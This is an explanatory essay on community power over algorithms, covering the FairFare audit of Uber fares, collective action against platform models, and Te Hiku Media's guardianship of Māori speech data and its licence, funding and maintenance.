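### An audit of Uber's share of the fare

In 2023, a Colorado bill to make ride-hailing companies disclose more had just failed, and some organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists because the lobbyists could cite internal data. A union in the state and a team of researchers then built a tool to collect their own data, as Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) report in *FairFare*.

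Drivers first complained about misleading offers of bonuses. But an offer disappears after 15 to 30 seconds and often arrives while the driver is on the road, so recording offers would have been dangerous. An organiser suggested the take rate instead, which is the percentage of a fare that the platform keeps:

take rate = platform fees ÷ (passenger's price − tip) × 100

The researchers proposed that drivers display a code that passengers could scan to enter what they had paid. Union members pointed out that a passenger might complain, which could get the driver "deactivated", meaning locked out of the app and so out of work. The team instead used Argyle, a company that retrieves payroll records with a worker's consent. Drivers link their Uber accounts to FairFare, which collects records of their past and future trips. Two researchers checked the data by taking rides together, one as driver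 and one as passenger, and comparing the records with what each saw in the app. The team left out Lyft because its records on Argyle did not show passengers' prices.

The union recruited 45 drivers by email, on WhatsApp and at the local airport. Their accounts supplied records of 76,625 rides going back to 2017. The last column of the table is calculated from the published averages.

| Rides | Number | Average price, with tip | Average tip | Average fee | Reported take rate | Average fee as share of average price without tip |
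|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76,625 | $24.71 | $2.82 | $7.44 | 30% | 34% |
| Surge pricing | 9,756 | $30.64 | $3.36 | $10.38 | 31% | 38% |
| Airport | 9,461 | $58.74 | $7.54 | $17.31 | 29% | 34% |

The last two columns probably differ because the reported figure averages the percentages of individual rides, so a cheap ride counts as much as an expensive one. The last column shows Uber's share of the money. Calacci and colleagues conclude that Uber kept a larger share both at the airport and during surges, when it raises prices because demand is high. They compare the most common take rates, which were 38.9% in surges and 27.2% otherwise. Uber's share of the money supports their conclusion about surges but not about airport rides, where the most common rate was barely higher (28.5% against 27.2%) and the average was slightly lower.

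The researchers also removed rides on which Uber lost money, for instance because of a discount, which raises the averages somewhat. And forty-five volunteers from one union can't represent all of Colorado's drivers. Still, nobody outside the company had better figures for these drivers, and the records came from the drivers' own accounts.

Before seeing their own figures, drivers guessed that Uber took 55% of their fares. It took 33%, which was well above the 21% they considered fair. The result was still awkward for the union, because drivers had been telling each other that Uber took much more. The rate fell from about 44% at its peak in 2021–2022 to about 24% in 2024, and then began to rise again.

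### What Colorado's lawmakers did

The researchers gave the union a first report in October 2023, in time for the next legislative session. On 5 June 2024 the governor signed Senate Bill 24-75. From February 2025, the law requires ride-hailing companies to show after each ride, on a single screen, what the passenger paid and what the driver received before tips. It also gives drivers more information about each offer, more time to consider it and a formal procedure for deactivations.

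The law sets no minimum pay and no limit on the take rate, and the companies had input on its wording. But any driver can now work out the take rate for a ride without asking the passenger.

It is hard to say how much the audit contributed. In one 45-minute interview, two union officers told the researchers that it had clarified what to put in the bill and made their case more credible. But the officers still wanted the researchers' help, and one of the researchers worked part-time for the union as an organiser. Calacci and colleagues disclose this and say they cannot trace any phrase in the law to their data. They also found that averages were less useful in the campaign than extreme cases, such as rides on which Uber kept 80% or more. When the data did not support what members had said, organisers looked for other data that did. Campaigners have always done this, but an audit's value as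 evidence depends on someone also publishing the figures that don't help the campaign, as the researchers did here.

Even so, the audit could help people an assistant can't reach, because the law covers every driver in the state, including those who never heard of FairFare. A simple before-and-after comparison wouldn't show whether it has raised their pay, because the take rate had already risen and fallen a great deal without the law. The organisers want to compare states with and without such laws, which may become possible since more than 500 drivers across the country had contributed data on over 800,000 rides by November 2024.

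Drivers took a risk by contributing their trip records, which show where and when they worked and can be enough to identify them. The researchers store names separately and delete a driver's data on request, but a court could order them to hand records over. Organisers said some drivers remained wary even after repeated invitations.

### When many users act together

An audit describes a system and leaves any change to lawmakers or employers. Users can also affect a system directly, because it learns from their data. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) sets out a theory of how much influence users could have.

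In the theory, a share *α* of a platform's users agree to change their own data in the same way, and the platform trains its model on all users' data. Success is the probability that the model then gives the result the group wants, such as recognising a skill on a résumé. The critical mass is the smallest *α* with which the group can reach a chosen level of success. One person among a million has practically no effect, whatever change they make.

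If the platform's classifier fits its data as well as any could, the group's success in the simplest case is at least

1 − *c*(1 − *α*)/*α*

where *c* measures how much the data of everyone else stand in the way. The table gives the guaranteed success for two values of *c*.

| Share of users taking part | *c* = 0.001 | *c* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 50% | No guarantee |
| 1% | 90% | 1% |
| 5% | 98% | 81% |
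| 10% | 99% | 91% |

Success rises steeply and then levels off, so recruiting the first 1% can matter far more than going from 5% to 10%. The critical mass also depends heavily on *c*. Reaching 90% success takes about 1% of users in the first column and about 9% in the second.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers, in more than 2,000 training runs of a language model that tags résumés with skills. Fewer than 100 altered résumés were enough for near-perfect success when members could also change the skill labels attached to them, and a few hundred were enough when they could not. The researchers ran these tests on their own models, whereas a real platform might notice the change, filter it out or punish the people behind it. Punishment could seriously harm freelancers who depend on the platform for work.

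### Rival groups and free riders

Several groups may also try to influence the same platform at once. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) studied two groups trying to influence the same résumé classifier for different purposes. Each group succeeded almost every time when it acted alone, but the success rate could drop to about 25% when both acted simultaneously, even though neither was trying to hinder the other. In a second experiment, with film recommendations, a group's size mattered more than how alike its members were.

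*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) models groups as adding to one another's weight when they want the same answer from the model and subtracting from it when they want different answers. Organisers rarely know who else is active, so *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on success that a group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others' sizes and plans.

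Adding members doesn't always help, because some will carry out the plan wrongly. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that such mistakes, especially in labels, reduce success. Organisers may therefore do better to coordinate a small group well than to recruit a larger one.

Free riders, who share in a benefit without helping to bring it about, are an older problem. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces the worry to the economist Mancur Olson, and notes that later researchers were more hopeful, having found many communities that manage shared resources well. Delivery apps show when free riding is tempting. In 2019 drivers for DoorDash, an American food-delivery company, urged one another to decline orders that paid less than $7, believing that the app raised the pay for an order each time someone refused it. Suppose an order starts at $4 and gains 25 cents with each refusal. A driver who accepts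 it after four refusals earns $5, and those who refused it earn nothing. If many drivers are waiting for work, as tends to be the case on platforms, someone will probably do this, and staying out of the campaign may pay better. If drivers are scarce, few others can take a refused order, so those who hold out are more likely to get their $7.

People with less at stake can sometimes act on behalf of those with more. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) works out conditions under which majority users can act together to make a recommender system serve a minority better while also benefiting the platform. This would spare the minority some of the risk, provided the majority had asked what the minority wanted.

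The theory applies to unjust causes as well as just ones. Hardt and colleagues think the users are legitimately pursuing their own interests, but acknowledge that the mathematics is close to that of "data poisoning", in which attackers corrupt a model's training data. If 1% of users can get a fair result for freelancers, the same methods could let a group of that size bury the work of an artist they hate. Marginalised groups would benefit most if they were better organised than their opponents, but they often have less time and money for organising.

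### What it takes to contest a decision

Many people's more immediate aim is to get a decision reversed or a system withdrawn. Pi and colleagues examined 43 disputes in which people made specific demands of a company or public body over an automated system. They chose the cases for variety and relied on public sources, so the study can't show how often challengers win. It also misses people who gave up before anyone reported on their dispute, and these people probably had the fewest resources.

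People who want to challenge a system first need information about it. Schoolteachers in Houston could not at first review the model that rated them, because it was proprietary. People in Europe have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. But Calacci and colleagues recount that platforms failed to comply when Worker Info Exchange, a London group, tried to collect such data on workers' behalf. Companies also dispute who is responsible. Workday, whose software screens job applicants, argued that it only supplied a tool and that employers made the decisions, but a court rejected the argument.

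Challenging a system can also take years, and the Idaho dispute over care budgets has lasted fourteen. The state would not disclose its formula, so the plaintiffs stopped trying to prove it wrong and argued instead that they had never had a meaningful chance to contest the cuts. This argument won them a court-ordered replacement in 2017, but the state had still not fully introduced it when Pi and colleagues wrote. By contrast, the British government introduced and abandoned its algorithm for school-leaving grades in the same year, 2020, because the harm was immediate, it was clear who had caused it, and the government had an easy alternative. A large, visible coalition helps but can't make up for the lack of a remedy. Several European regulators have fined the face-recognition company Clearview AI, for example, but it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction.

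People who challenge these systems also take personal risks. Drivers who ask passengers about fares can lose their work, and people who complain may not be believed. When a user reported harmful advice from a chatbot run by NEDA, an American eating-disorder charity, a vice-president accused the user of making it up. The charity acknowledged the problem only after evidence and public attention had grown.

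Pi and colleagues conclude that denial and delay shift the burden of proving harm onto challengers, and most affect marginalised people and others with few resources. In Arkansas, an algorithm substantially cut home care for nearly half of the recipients. Officials pointed to recipients whose hours had risen, and argued that the others had to go through the agency's appeals process before they could sue. Those recipients therefore had to fight the state while receiving less care. The state eventually abandoned the system after lawsuits and a public outcry.

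Shared tools can take over some of this work. In *FareShare*, Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2025) worked for six months with the largest ride-hailing drivers' union in Washington State to build software that estimates the wages a deactivated driver has lost, a figure the union's lawyers need for arbitration. They found it could cut the calculation time by more than 95%. The union could use the time saved to represent more drivers, but each would still have to get by without income from the app until the arbitrator decided.

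## Keeping control: ownership, money and law

The drivers' union in Washington State can keep using its wage calculator only if somebody repairs the software, pays for a server and has the right to run it. A community can lose a tool it helped design when a grant runs out, the programmer takes another job or a company copies the data.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, has dealt with these risks for years. It built speech recognition for te reo Māori, the Māori language, from recordings made by its community, and it has kept control of both the recordings and the models.

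### Authority over the recordings

Data sovereignty is a people's authority over data about them, their language and their land. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network of Indigenous researchers, set out what this requires in the CARE principles:

- Collective benefit: the people the data concern should gain from their use.
- Authority to control: those people decide, through their own institutions, who may collect, see and use the data.
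- Responsibility: anyone who works with the data has to show how the work supports the people's self-determination, for example by training them or strengthening their language.
- Ethics: the people's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, and they judge the harms and benefits, including those of future uses.

The Alliance meant CARE to complement the older FAIR principles, under which scientists try to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. An archive could meet all four FAIR principles and still let a stranger sell recordings of somebody's grandparents. CARE covers who makes decisions about data and who benefits from it, but nobody can sue over a breach unless a law or contract includes the principles. CARE also works best where a people already has an institution entitled to decide.

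Te Hiku is such an institution, because it belongs collectively to five tribes, or *iwi*. In *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, Te Hiku Media (2022) describes its role as *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and says it doesn't own the data in its care. The station began broadcasting in 1990 and recorded elders who had grown up speaking the language. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of audio. Transcribing the audio by hand was slow, so the station set out to teach computers the language.

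To do that, Te Hiku needed recordings with matching text. The station asked people to read phrases aloud into an app and collected more than 300 hours in the first ten days, according to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Te Hiku attributes this response to the trust it had built as a radio station. A company without that history would probably have had to pay for the recordings.

Some recordings come from other guardians, who set their own terms. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) lists the conditions on which the public broadcaster supplied old programmes to Te Hiku. Nobody may make money from access to the programmes or reuse them beyond what the two sides agreed, and the tools must be reviewed for how well they handle dialects and names that have gone out of use.

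### A small model against large ones

Te Hiku trained its first model on nearly 400 hours of labelled speech. The usual measure of such a model is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku has cut this rate from 27% to 10%. Someone correcting the transcript of a 1,000-word interview would have about 100 mistakes to fix instead of 270.

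The later model has 120 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), while OpenAI's Whisper has 1,550 million. Te Hiku reported that its 2023 model was at least 50% more accurate than models from Meta and OpenAI in both te reo Māori and New Zealand English. This claim appears on *Data Science platform*, a page from MBIE, the government ministry that funds the work. Te Hiku didn't explain there how it calculated the figure, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

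The choice of test matters too. FLEURS, a common test, has only four Māori speakers, two of whom pronounce the language poorly, and its sentences are translations from Wikipedia with many grammatical errors. Te Hiku therefore made its own test, with 37 speakers and three times as many different words. Te Hiku gave most weight to speakers born before 1930, because learners want to sound like them.

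As Te Hiku's model improved on these older speakers, it got worse on FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues take this as a sign that FLEURS is a bad test, and the errors in FLEURS support that view. But Te Hiku's own test data came from the archive that also supplied much of its training data, and both lean towards the dialect of the far north. A fairer comparison would use new recordings from another region. It would also need current commercial models, since the published results stop in May 2024.

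### Refusing to sell, and the licence

Te Hiku has turned down commercial buyers. Donavyn Coffey reported for Wired UK in 2021 that one of them was Lionbridge, an American supplier of training data. The station also decided not to release its Māori data openly and wrote a guardianship licence under which any benefit from the data goes back to the people it came from.

Outsiders can still use some of the tools. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, people may send audio to its transcription service if their purpose fits Māori customs and values, and they keep guardianship of that audio. Kukutai (2024) lists surveillance, tracking and building collections of Māori language data among the forbidden uses. Without the ban on building collections, a competitor could use the service to transcribe thousands of hours of audio and train a rival model on the transcripts. When others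 ask for access, Te Hiku gives priority to Indigenous communities and their supporters, according to *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*.

A licence binds only the people who accept it. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of te reo Māori. The Māori audio is more than three times the amount of labelled speech used to train Te Hiku's first model. *8th February 2023* (Willison, 2023) quotes Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language project, asking who had given OpenAI "the right to create a derived work from that data" and then release it to everyone. The licence couldn't keep the language away from OpenAI and could protect only what Te Hiku held, including the carefully transcribed recordings of elders.

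Māori disagree about whether that is enough. At a summit in November 2026, the technologist Amber Craig argued for keeping data in Māori hands and criticised giving it to companies that "don't care about us" (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*). Taiuru goes further in *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?* and says voice recognition of the language is colonisation, whoever builds it. Taiuru also criticises Māori who coin new technical terms but don't share them, or who charge for dictionaries. Yet Taiuru has written five further licences based on Te Hiku's, so the dispute is partly about how to control such technology once it exists.

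### Masakhane and the case for open data

Masakhane, the volunteer network for African languages, made nearly the opposite choice and publishes most of its code, models and datasets. For MasakhaNER, a dataset from 2021, its members marked the names of people, places and organisations in news articles in ten languages and put the results online. A student in Kampala can build on work done in Lagos without asking permission or paying.

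Openness suits Masakhane partly because many of the people working on Africa's around 2,000 languages have no budget. It would also be hard to say who could license Swahili, which has tens of millions of speakers in several countries, whereas Te Hiku answers to five tribes and can ask them about licensing.

Restrictions have also hurt Masakhane. Some of its early translation models were trained on JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witness publications in more than 300 languages, because little else was available for many African languages. The religious organisation's terms forbade this kind of use, and it refused when Masakhane asked for permission.

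The strongest argument for restricting data is that the decision is reversible. Te Hiku can open its archive later, whereas Masakhane can't take back a dataset that a company has already downloaded. The main drawback is for the community itself. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* acknowledges that knowledge kept from outsiders may also be kept from a people's own members, so that nobody passes it on. This is a serious risk for Te Hiku, because 84% of the five tribes' members live outside the far north and depend on getting the recordings online.

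For a small language with a trusted institution, starting with restrictions seems wiser. Where no such institution exists, restrictions may mean that nobody builds anything. Researchers at the University of Pretoria helped write an intermediate licence, Nwulite Obodo, under which people in developing countries can use a dataset on easy terms while users in richer countries owe something in return. Such a licence could let the student in Kampala use the data for free and still obtain something from a large company, provided somebody has the money to enforce it.

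### Who pays

Te Hiku's independence from technology companies depends heavily on New Zealand government funding. The main grant is NZ$13 million over seven years from 2020 (Scoop, *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*). That is about $1.86 million a year, or about $169,000 for each of the 11 people on the data science team in 2024, and it also has to cover equipment and all other costs. In 2023 the ministry added a smaller grant for a bilingual tool for climate research (MBIE).

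The main grant ends in 2027, and other public money for Māori media has become less certain. A Māori-language radio news service that had run for nearly two decades closed on 31 March 2026. In Scoop's *Disgraceful Decision*, a critic attacks the closure, which Te Māngai Pāho, the state's Māori broadcasting funder, attributed to a 25% cut in its own funding. Two months later the government announced $48 million for Māori broadcasting over four years, but the funder did not yet know how it would be divided (Te Māngai Pāho (2026)). Te Hiku had won up to $850,000 for regional news in an earlier round (Te Māngai Pāho). That money helps keep the station going, but it is for news reporting rather than speech research.

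Public funders can withdraw support suddenly, as they did in the United States in 2025. On 20 January President Trump ordered agencies to end "equity-related" grants as far as the law allowed, six months before his order on "woke" AI. By early summer the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's academic computer science, had ended more than 1,500 grants worth over $1 billion. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), staff who signed a public protest in June counted 2,100 terminated grants worth about $9.5 billion. Both totals give the full value of the awards, including money already spent. The grants covered many subjects, and only a small part of the money can have been for machine learning.

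The courts gave researchers partial victories:

- In June 2025 William Young, a federal judge in Boston, ruled that the NIH had acted arbitrarily and ordered it to restore grants to the researchers and states that had sued.
- On 21 August the Supreme Court suspended that order by five votes to four. About $783 million was at stake. The majority thought that claims for grant money probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government. A different majority left in place Young's ruling against the NIH's policy guidance.
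- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ordered several agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers, partly because ending a grant for supporting diversity probably violates freedom of speech. An appeals court refused that August to suspend her order.
- In December 2025 the NIH settled part of the Boston case by agreeing to review applications it had shelved, without promising to fund them.

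Under the Supreme Court's provisional order, researchers can challenge a policy in an ordinary federal court but may have to go to the Court of Federal Claims for the money. That court can award damages but usually can't make an agency restart a project, and a team's staff may have left by the time it wins. In August 2025, Trump also told agencies to add terms to their grants that let them end any grant that no longer serves their priorities, which makes future terminations easier to defend.

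A community can't do much about a change of government, but it can avoid relying on a single grant and keep its own copy of the data, code and passwords so that another host can take over.

### Who keeps it running

Maintenance takes judgement as well as money. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes an update meant to stop the model from losing text when a second speaker joined a conversation. The update lowered the overall error rate, but Te Hiku's language specialists noticed a new fault. Many people in the far north pronounce the written "wh" as "h". Earlier models had handled this, but the new one sometimes turned *whakamua*, "forward", into the meaningless *haka mua*.

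The specialists held back the release. The engineers suspected that 930 extra hours of English had taught the model to write "h" whenever it heard the sound. They fixed the problem by adding about 90 hours of speech from around the country and more than 500 hours of artificial examples that switch between the languages. A company looking only at the average would probably have released the update, but Te Hiku was paying people who spoke the dialect to check it, and they had the authority to stop it.

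Who can make and pay for such decisions depends partly on the legal form of the organisation. The table compares four common forms.

| Form | Who decides | If the grant ends | If key staff leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Members, usually with one vote each | Members pay more, or vote to close or sell | Members have to find and pay a replacement |
| Data trust | Trustees with a legal duty to the people who benefit | The duty continues, but a trust without income can't run a server | A court can appoint new trustees, but it won't find a programmer |
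| University hosting | Researchers and the university | The service often stops unless they win another grant | Students graduate and take their knowledge with them |
| Public ownership | Officials, under elected politicians | The budget is safest if the law requires the work | The office can usually hire for the same post |

A cooperative gives its members the most direct control, but low-paid workers may not be able to afford the dues. A data trust is better at preventing a sale against people's interests than at keeping a service running. Te Hiku, a charity whose trustees represent the five tribes, has some of the strengths of both. It also has a radio station, so it would not have to close if its research funding stopped.

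Universities are good places to start a tool. At the University of Waikato, a team built a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect of te reo Māori from only 7 hours and 45 minutes of recordings, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). Eng, who helped build it, now works for a company that makes precision tools. The project's senior researcher, Te Taka Keegan, is still at the university, so the voice still has a guardian, but someone else may have to fix the code. Users can also lose a university service that has no backup, as they did when an outage stopped the feminicide alerts for more than three months.

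Public ownership is more stable when the law requires the public body to do the work. Santa Clara County, for example, must keep looking for racial covenants even if the Stanford researchers lose interest. But a public body may also be the institution that a community wants to hold to account, and its ownership of the tool then makes that harder.

### What small groups can do for themselves

Technical work has become much cheaper for all these organisations. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. By November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison was running one with 27 billion parameters, Qwen 3.8, on a laptop (Willison). Compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, a model of that size takes up about 13.5 gigabytes. The covenant researchers had already used a smaller open-weight model to search 5.2 million pages, at a cost of $258.

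Coding agents, which write, run and repair software on instruction, reduce the need for an in-house programmer. If the city changes its complaint form and the tenants' classifier stops working, a volunteer can ask an agent to find the fault. But the agent can't tell the volunteer what tenants would count as a heating complaint, just as Te Hiku's engineers didn't learn about *whakamua* from a falling error rate. Projects still need people who know the community, and can spend more of their budgets on them.

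Communities still depend partly on the makers of the largest models. Molamohammadi, Le Roux and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Interconnected Axes of Heterogeneity in Machine Learning*, cite an estimate that the computing power used to train the largest models grew 300,000-fold in six years. Communities can adapt models of that size but can't afford to make them, and the makers have already chosen the training data. Molamohammadi and colleagues therefore extend the concern about data sovereignty to models.

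Te Hiku has reduced its dependence more than most. The station has its own server in Kaitāia, its home town, and Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, advises other communities not to store their data on "free" platforms such as YouTube and Facebook. But Te Hiku built its speech models with chips and a toolkit from NVIDIA, as the company's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* explains. Its pronunciation app reaches many users through Apple's store, and its first speech model used DeepSpeech, free software that Mozilla has since stopped developing.

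Some of these kinds of dependence are more dangerous than others. If NVIDIA discontinued its toolkit, Te Hiku would still have working copies of the toolkit and its own model. A group that sends every request to a company's hosted model can lose its tool when the company raises the price or changes the terms, and the company sees everything the group sends. Open weights avoid both problems, but the training data may still have been collected without permission. Te Hiku wanted to use only data collected with permission, so it trained its own model, although it could have saved work by adapting Whisper.

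### What law stands behind it

Te Hiku's guardianship has a weak legal basis. Copyright and contract law were written to protect owners and people who sign agreements, not the duties to ancestors and descendants that a guardian claims. University of Waikato's *TKRI IP Guidelines* (2024) call for New Zealand's intellectual property law to recognise guardianship of Māori knowledge, which Wai 262, a long-running claim before the Waitangi Tribunal, had also sought. Until that happens, communities have to write protection into each contract. Under the local Far North District Council's *Tangata Whenua Data Privacy & IP Agreement Template*, cultural and mapping data remain Māori property, but the agreement can't bind a company that has never dealt with the council or the tribes.

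Under Germany's Works Constitution Act of 1972, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, a body the employees elect, before introducing technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Software that ranks warehouse workers by speed would therefore need the council's agreement.

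If the two sides can't agree, a committee with equal numbers from each and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. A council can also ask a labour court to stop an employer who goes ahead without it. Since 2021 the law has presumed that a council assessing an AI system needs an expert, whom the employer pays for. This is partnership on Arnstein's ladder, since neither side can act alone, and it includes the independent technical advice she thought residents needed.

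In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The employees used it in a browser through their own accounts, so the employer couldn't see what they typed or otherwise use it to monitor them. The council's right to block systems that monitor staff did not cover one that couldn't, even if it might change or replace their work. Many small German firms have no works council, and tenants, patients and job applicants have no comparable body to elect.

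## Whether design can escape the social structure

Te Hiku Media controls its recordings, but it trains its models on NVIDIA's chips, with government money, under laws written mainly to protect owners. Some critics conclude from facts like these that software can't do much about oppression, however well its designers share decisions or write licences. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Social structure keeps oppression going.
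2. A machine-learning tool comes out of that structure, which supplies its data, money and machines, and the structure's institutions run it.
3. Nothing that an oppressive structure makes and runs can reduce the oppression.
4. So no machine-learning tool can reduce oppression.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the first two largely are.

### How a structure supports oppression

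Iris Marion Young, who listed the five faces of oppression, later explained structural injustice through an invented single mother called Sandy. Himmelreich and Lim retell the story in *AI and Structural Injustice*. A developer buys Sandy's building and she has to leave. She can't afford anything near her job, so she chooses a flat 45 minutes away and spends her savings on a car to get to work. The new landlord then asks for three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has, and she and her children may become homeless.

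Everyone Sandy dealt with may have been polite and law-abiding. The harm comes from how rents, deposits, transport and job locations combine, like the wires of Frye's birdcage. An auditor who checked each landlord's decision for bias might find nothing wrong.

People are more to blame for some structural injustices than for others. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies the philosopher Maeve McKeown's work on this distinction to AI evaluation. McKeown calls a structural injustice avoidable if powerful people could change the structure but don't, and deliberate if they maintain it for their own gain. McKeown counts homelessness as avoidable. Racial covenants were deliberate, but even they depended on routine work by county clerks and on courts willing to enforce them.

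Social structure also shapes a tool before anyone labels the training data. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, report that in the United States cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which mostly affects Black people. The two diseases are similarly severe. Researchers choose problems partly based on the funding and digital records available, so a hospital is more likely to get a model for cystic fibrosis than for sickle cell anaemia.

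The health care program that selected patients by predicted cost is another example. Himmelreich and Lim list possible reasons why hospitals spend less on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, including doctors' assumptions, the distance to a clinic and patients' distrust of medicine. An engineer can make the program predict illness instead of cost, but that wouldn't change how far patients live from a clinic.

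Tools vary in how much they depend on an oppressive structure, though. Te Hiku asked its own community for recordings, and volunteers in Chicago replaced the police's categories with their own. Himmelreich and Lim also leave open whether AI is itself part of what the philosopher John Rawls called the basic structure, the major institutions that distribute rights and advantages. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that it is. If he is right, who builds AI matters even more, but changing how landlords' software screens tenants would also change a small part of the structure itself.

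### Lynching statistics from white newspapers

The claim that nothing made by an oppressive structure can reduce oppression is much harder to defend. In *The Red Record* (1895), the journalist Ida B. Wells-Barnett used the words of white Southerners against lynching, writing that "out of their own mouths shall the murderers be condemned." Southern politicians, editors and bishops justified the killings as revenge for the rape of white women. Wells-Barnett answered with the *Chicago Tribune*'s annual lists of lynchings, which gave the accusation against each victim. The *Tribune*, though a leading Northern paper, compiled the lists from reports that white people had sent from the South.

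The table adds up every accusation of rape, including attempted, alleged and suspected rape.

| Year | Black people lynched | Accused of any kind of rape | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1892 | 160 | 57 | 36% |
| 1893 | 159 | 52 | 33% |
| 1894 | 134 | 41 | 31% |

The share for 1893 is approximate, because the accusations printed for that year add up to only 150. Wells-Barnett says that fewer than a third of the victims were charged with rape, which is true in each year if one leaves out attempted rape. Whether or not attempted rape is included, about two-thirds of the people killed had not been accused of the crime that was supposed to explain lynching. Mobs killed some of them for asking a white woman to marry them, for "conjuring", or for no stated offence.

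Wells-Barnett used only incidents that the *Tribune* vouched for, so that nobody could accuse her of exaggerating. This made her argument stronger, because her opponents could hardly dismiss reports written by their own side.

A critic could reply that white newspapers supplied only the raw material, and that a Black journalist decided what to do with it. The Fair Housing Act is a better test, because the structure both made and ran it. The federal government adopted the Act after having graded Black neighbourhoods as bad risks. If the Act helped to close the gap in returns on homes in those neighbourhoods, even for a few decades, then an institution can reduce an oppression it helped to create.

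The critics' claim also implies that political movements are as useless as software, which few of them believe. Strikes, lawsuits and protest marches depend on wages, courts and streets that the structure provides, so if nothing from inside the structure could reduce oppression, these could not reduce it either. Lin and Chen explain why the structure leaves some room for change. In Young's account it exists only "in action", so the people who sustain it through their daily actions can also act differently.

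A weaker claim is defensible, namely that institutions tend to absorb a tool that challenges them unless control of the tool and the conditions around it also change. They do this by using the tool for their old purposes, ignoring its results, or taking back elsewhere what people have gained. Wells-Barnett's figures on lynching were sound, but her enemies had already destroyed her property in Memphis and driven her out of the city for an editorial on the subject. She asked readers to support a resolution in Congress for an official investigation with a budget of $25,000. Congress did not make lynching a federal hate crime until 2022.

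Many designers already accept something like this. Wang and colleagues, who worked with justice practitioners to develop a test for language models, write that even well-intentioned researchers can't design suitable solutions without confronting privilege and power. The weaker claim is a prediction about what usually happens, so evidence can support or undermine it, and it also gives designers something to do about the problem.

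### What Lorde meant by the master's tools

The most famous statement of the objection is the poet Audre Lorde's line that "the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house." Lorde was not talking about machines, although it is easy to read the line as a warning against using computers for social justice.

*The Master's Tools Will Never Dismantle the Master's House* (Lorde, 1979) was a speech to a feminist conference in New York. Lorde had agreed to comment on papers about differences of race, sexuality, class and age among American women. But hers was the only panel with any contribution from Black feminists and lesbians, and at the last minute the organisers found the two Black women who presented. They phoned Lorde twice and treated this as consultation.

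The tools Lorde had in mind were habits of thinking and organising. One was ignoring differences between women, or at best tolerating them, whereas she saw them as a source of strength. Another was expecting women of colour to educate white women about racism, which she called a diversion of energy and compared to women having to educate men.

These criticisms apply to some machine-learning projects. A classifier for feminicide that works for women in general but fails for Black and Indigenous women repeats the omission Lorde described. A company that waits until a week before launch to call a community group is treating consultation as a formality, as the organisers did with Lorde. A participatory project that asks residents to explain racism to its engineers without pay also diverts their energy.

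The speech gives no reason to think that a statistical method is one of the master's tools in this sense. Anyone applying Lorde's conclusion to a particular system has to show that the system depends on the kind of exclusion she criticised. Lorde also accepts that the master's tools "may allow us temporarily to beat him at his own game". A family that keeps its home because volunteers spotted a faulty eviction notice has won this kind of victory. It may be temporary and it leaves the landlord's power intact, but the family has good reason to want it.

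Corbman's *Tool Optimism* uses archives, including Lorde's own papers, to place the speech in its historical context. Corbman warns against the comfortable story that feminism became intersectional soon afterwards, which makes white feminism sound like a thing of the past. Computing researchers could easily tell a similar story about themselves, because comparing results for a few more subgroups is much easier than changing who runs the project.

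### Predicting the future from an unjust past

Another objection is that machine learning projects patterns from old records into the future. To do this, it must reduce people to a fixed set of measurements, which leaves out most of their circumstances. *Algorithmic Injustices* (Birhane and Cummins, 2019) argues that such tools embed and perpetuate historical injustice, and that technical repairs rarely put the people most affected at the centre. It proposes starting from those people, with an ethics based on relationships.

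A model trained on records of unequal treatment can perpetuate it. In an invented example, two districts have the same amount of crime, but last year the police recorded 60 offences in one and 40 in the other because they had more officers in the first. A model trained on these records sends 60 of the next 100 patrols to the first district and 40 to the second. If each patrol records one offence, the new records again show 60 and 40. Because the records match the prediction every year, collecting more data of the same kind will never show that the districts have equal crime.

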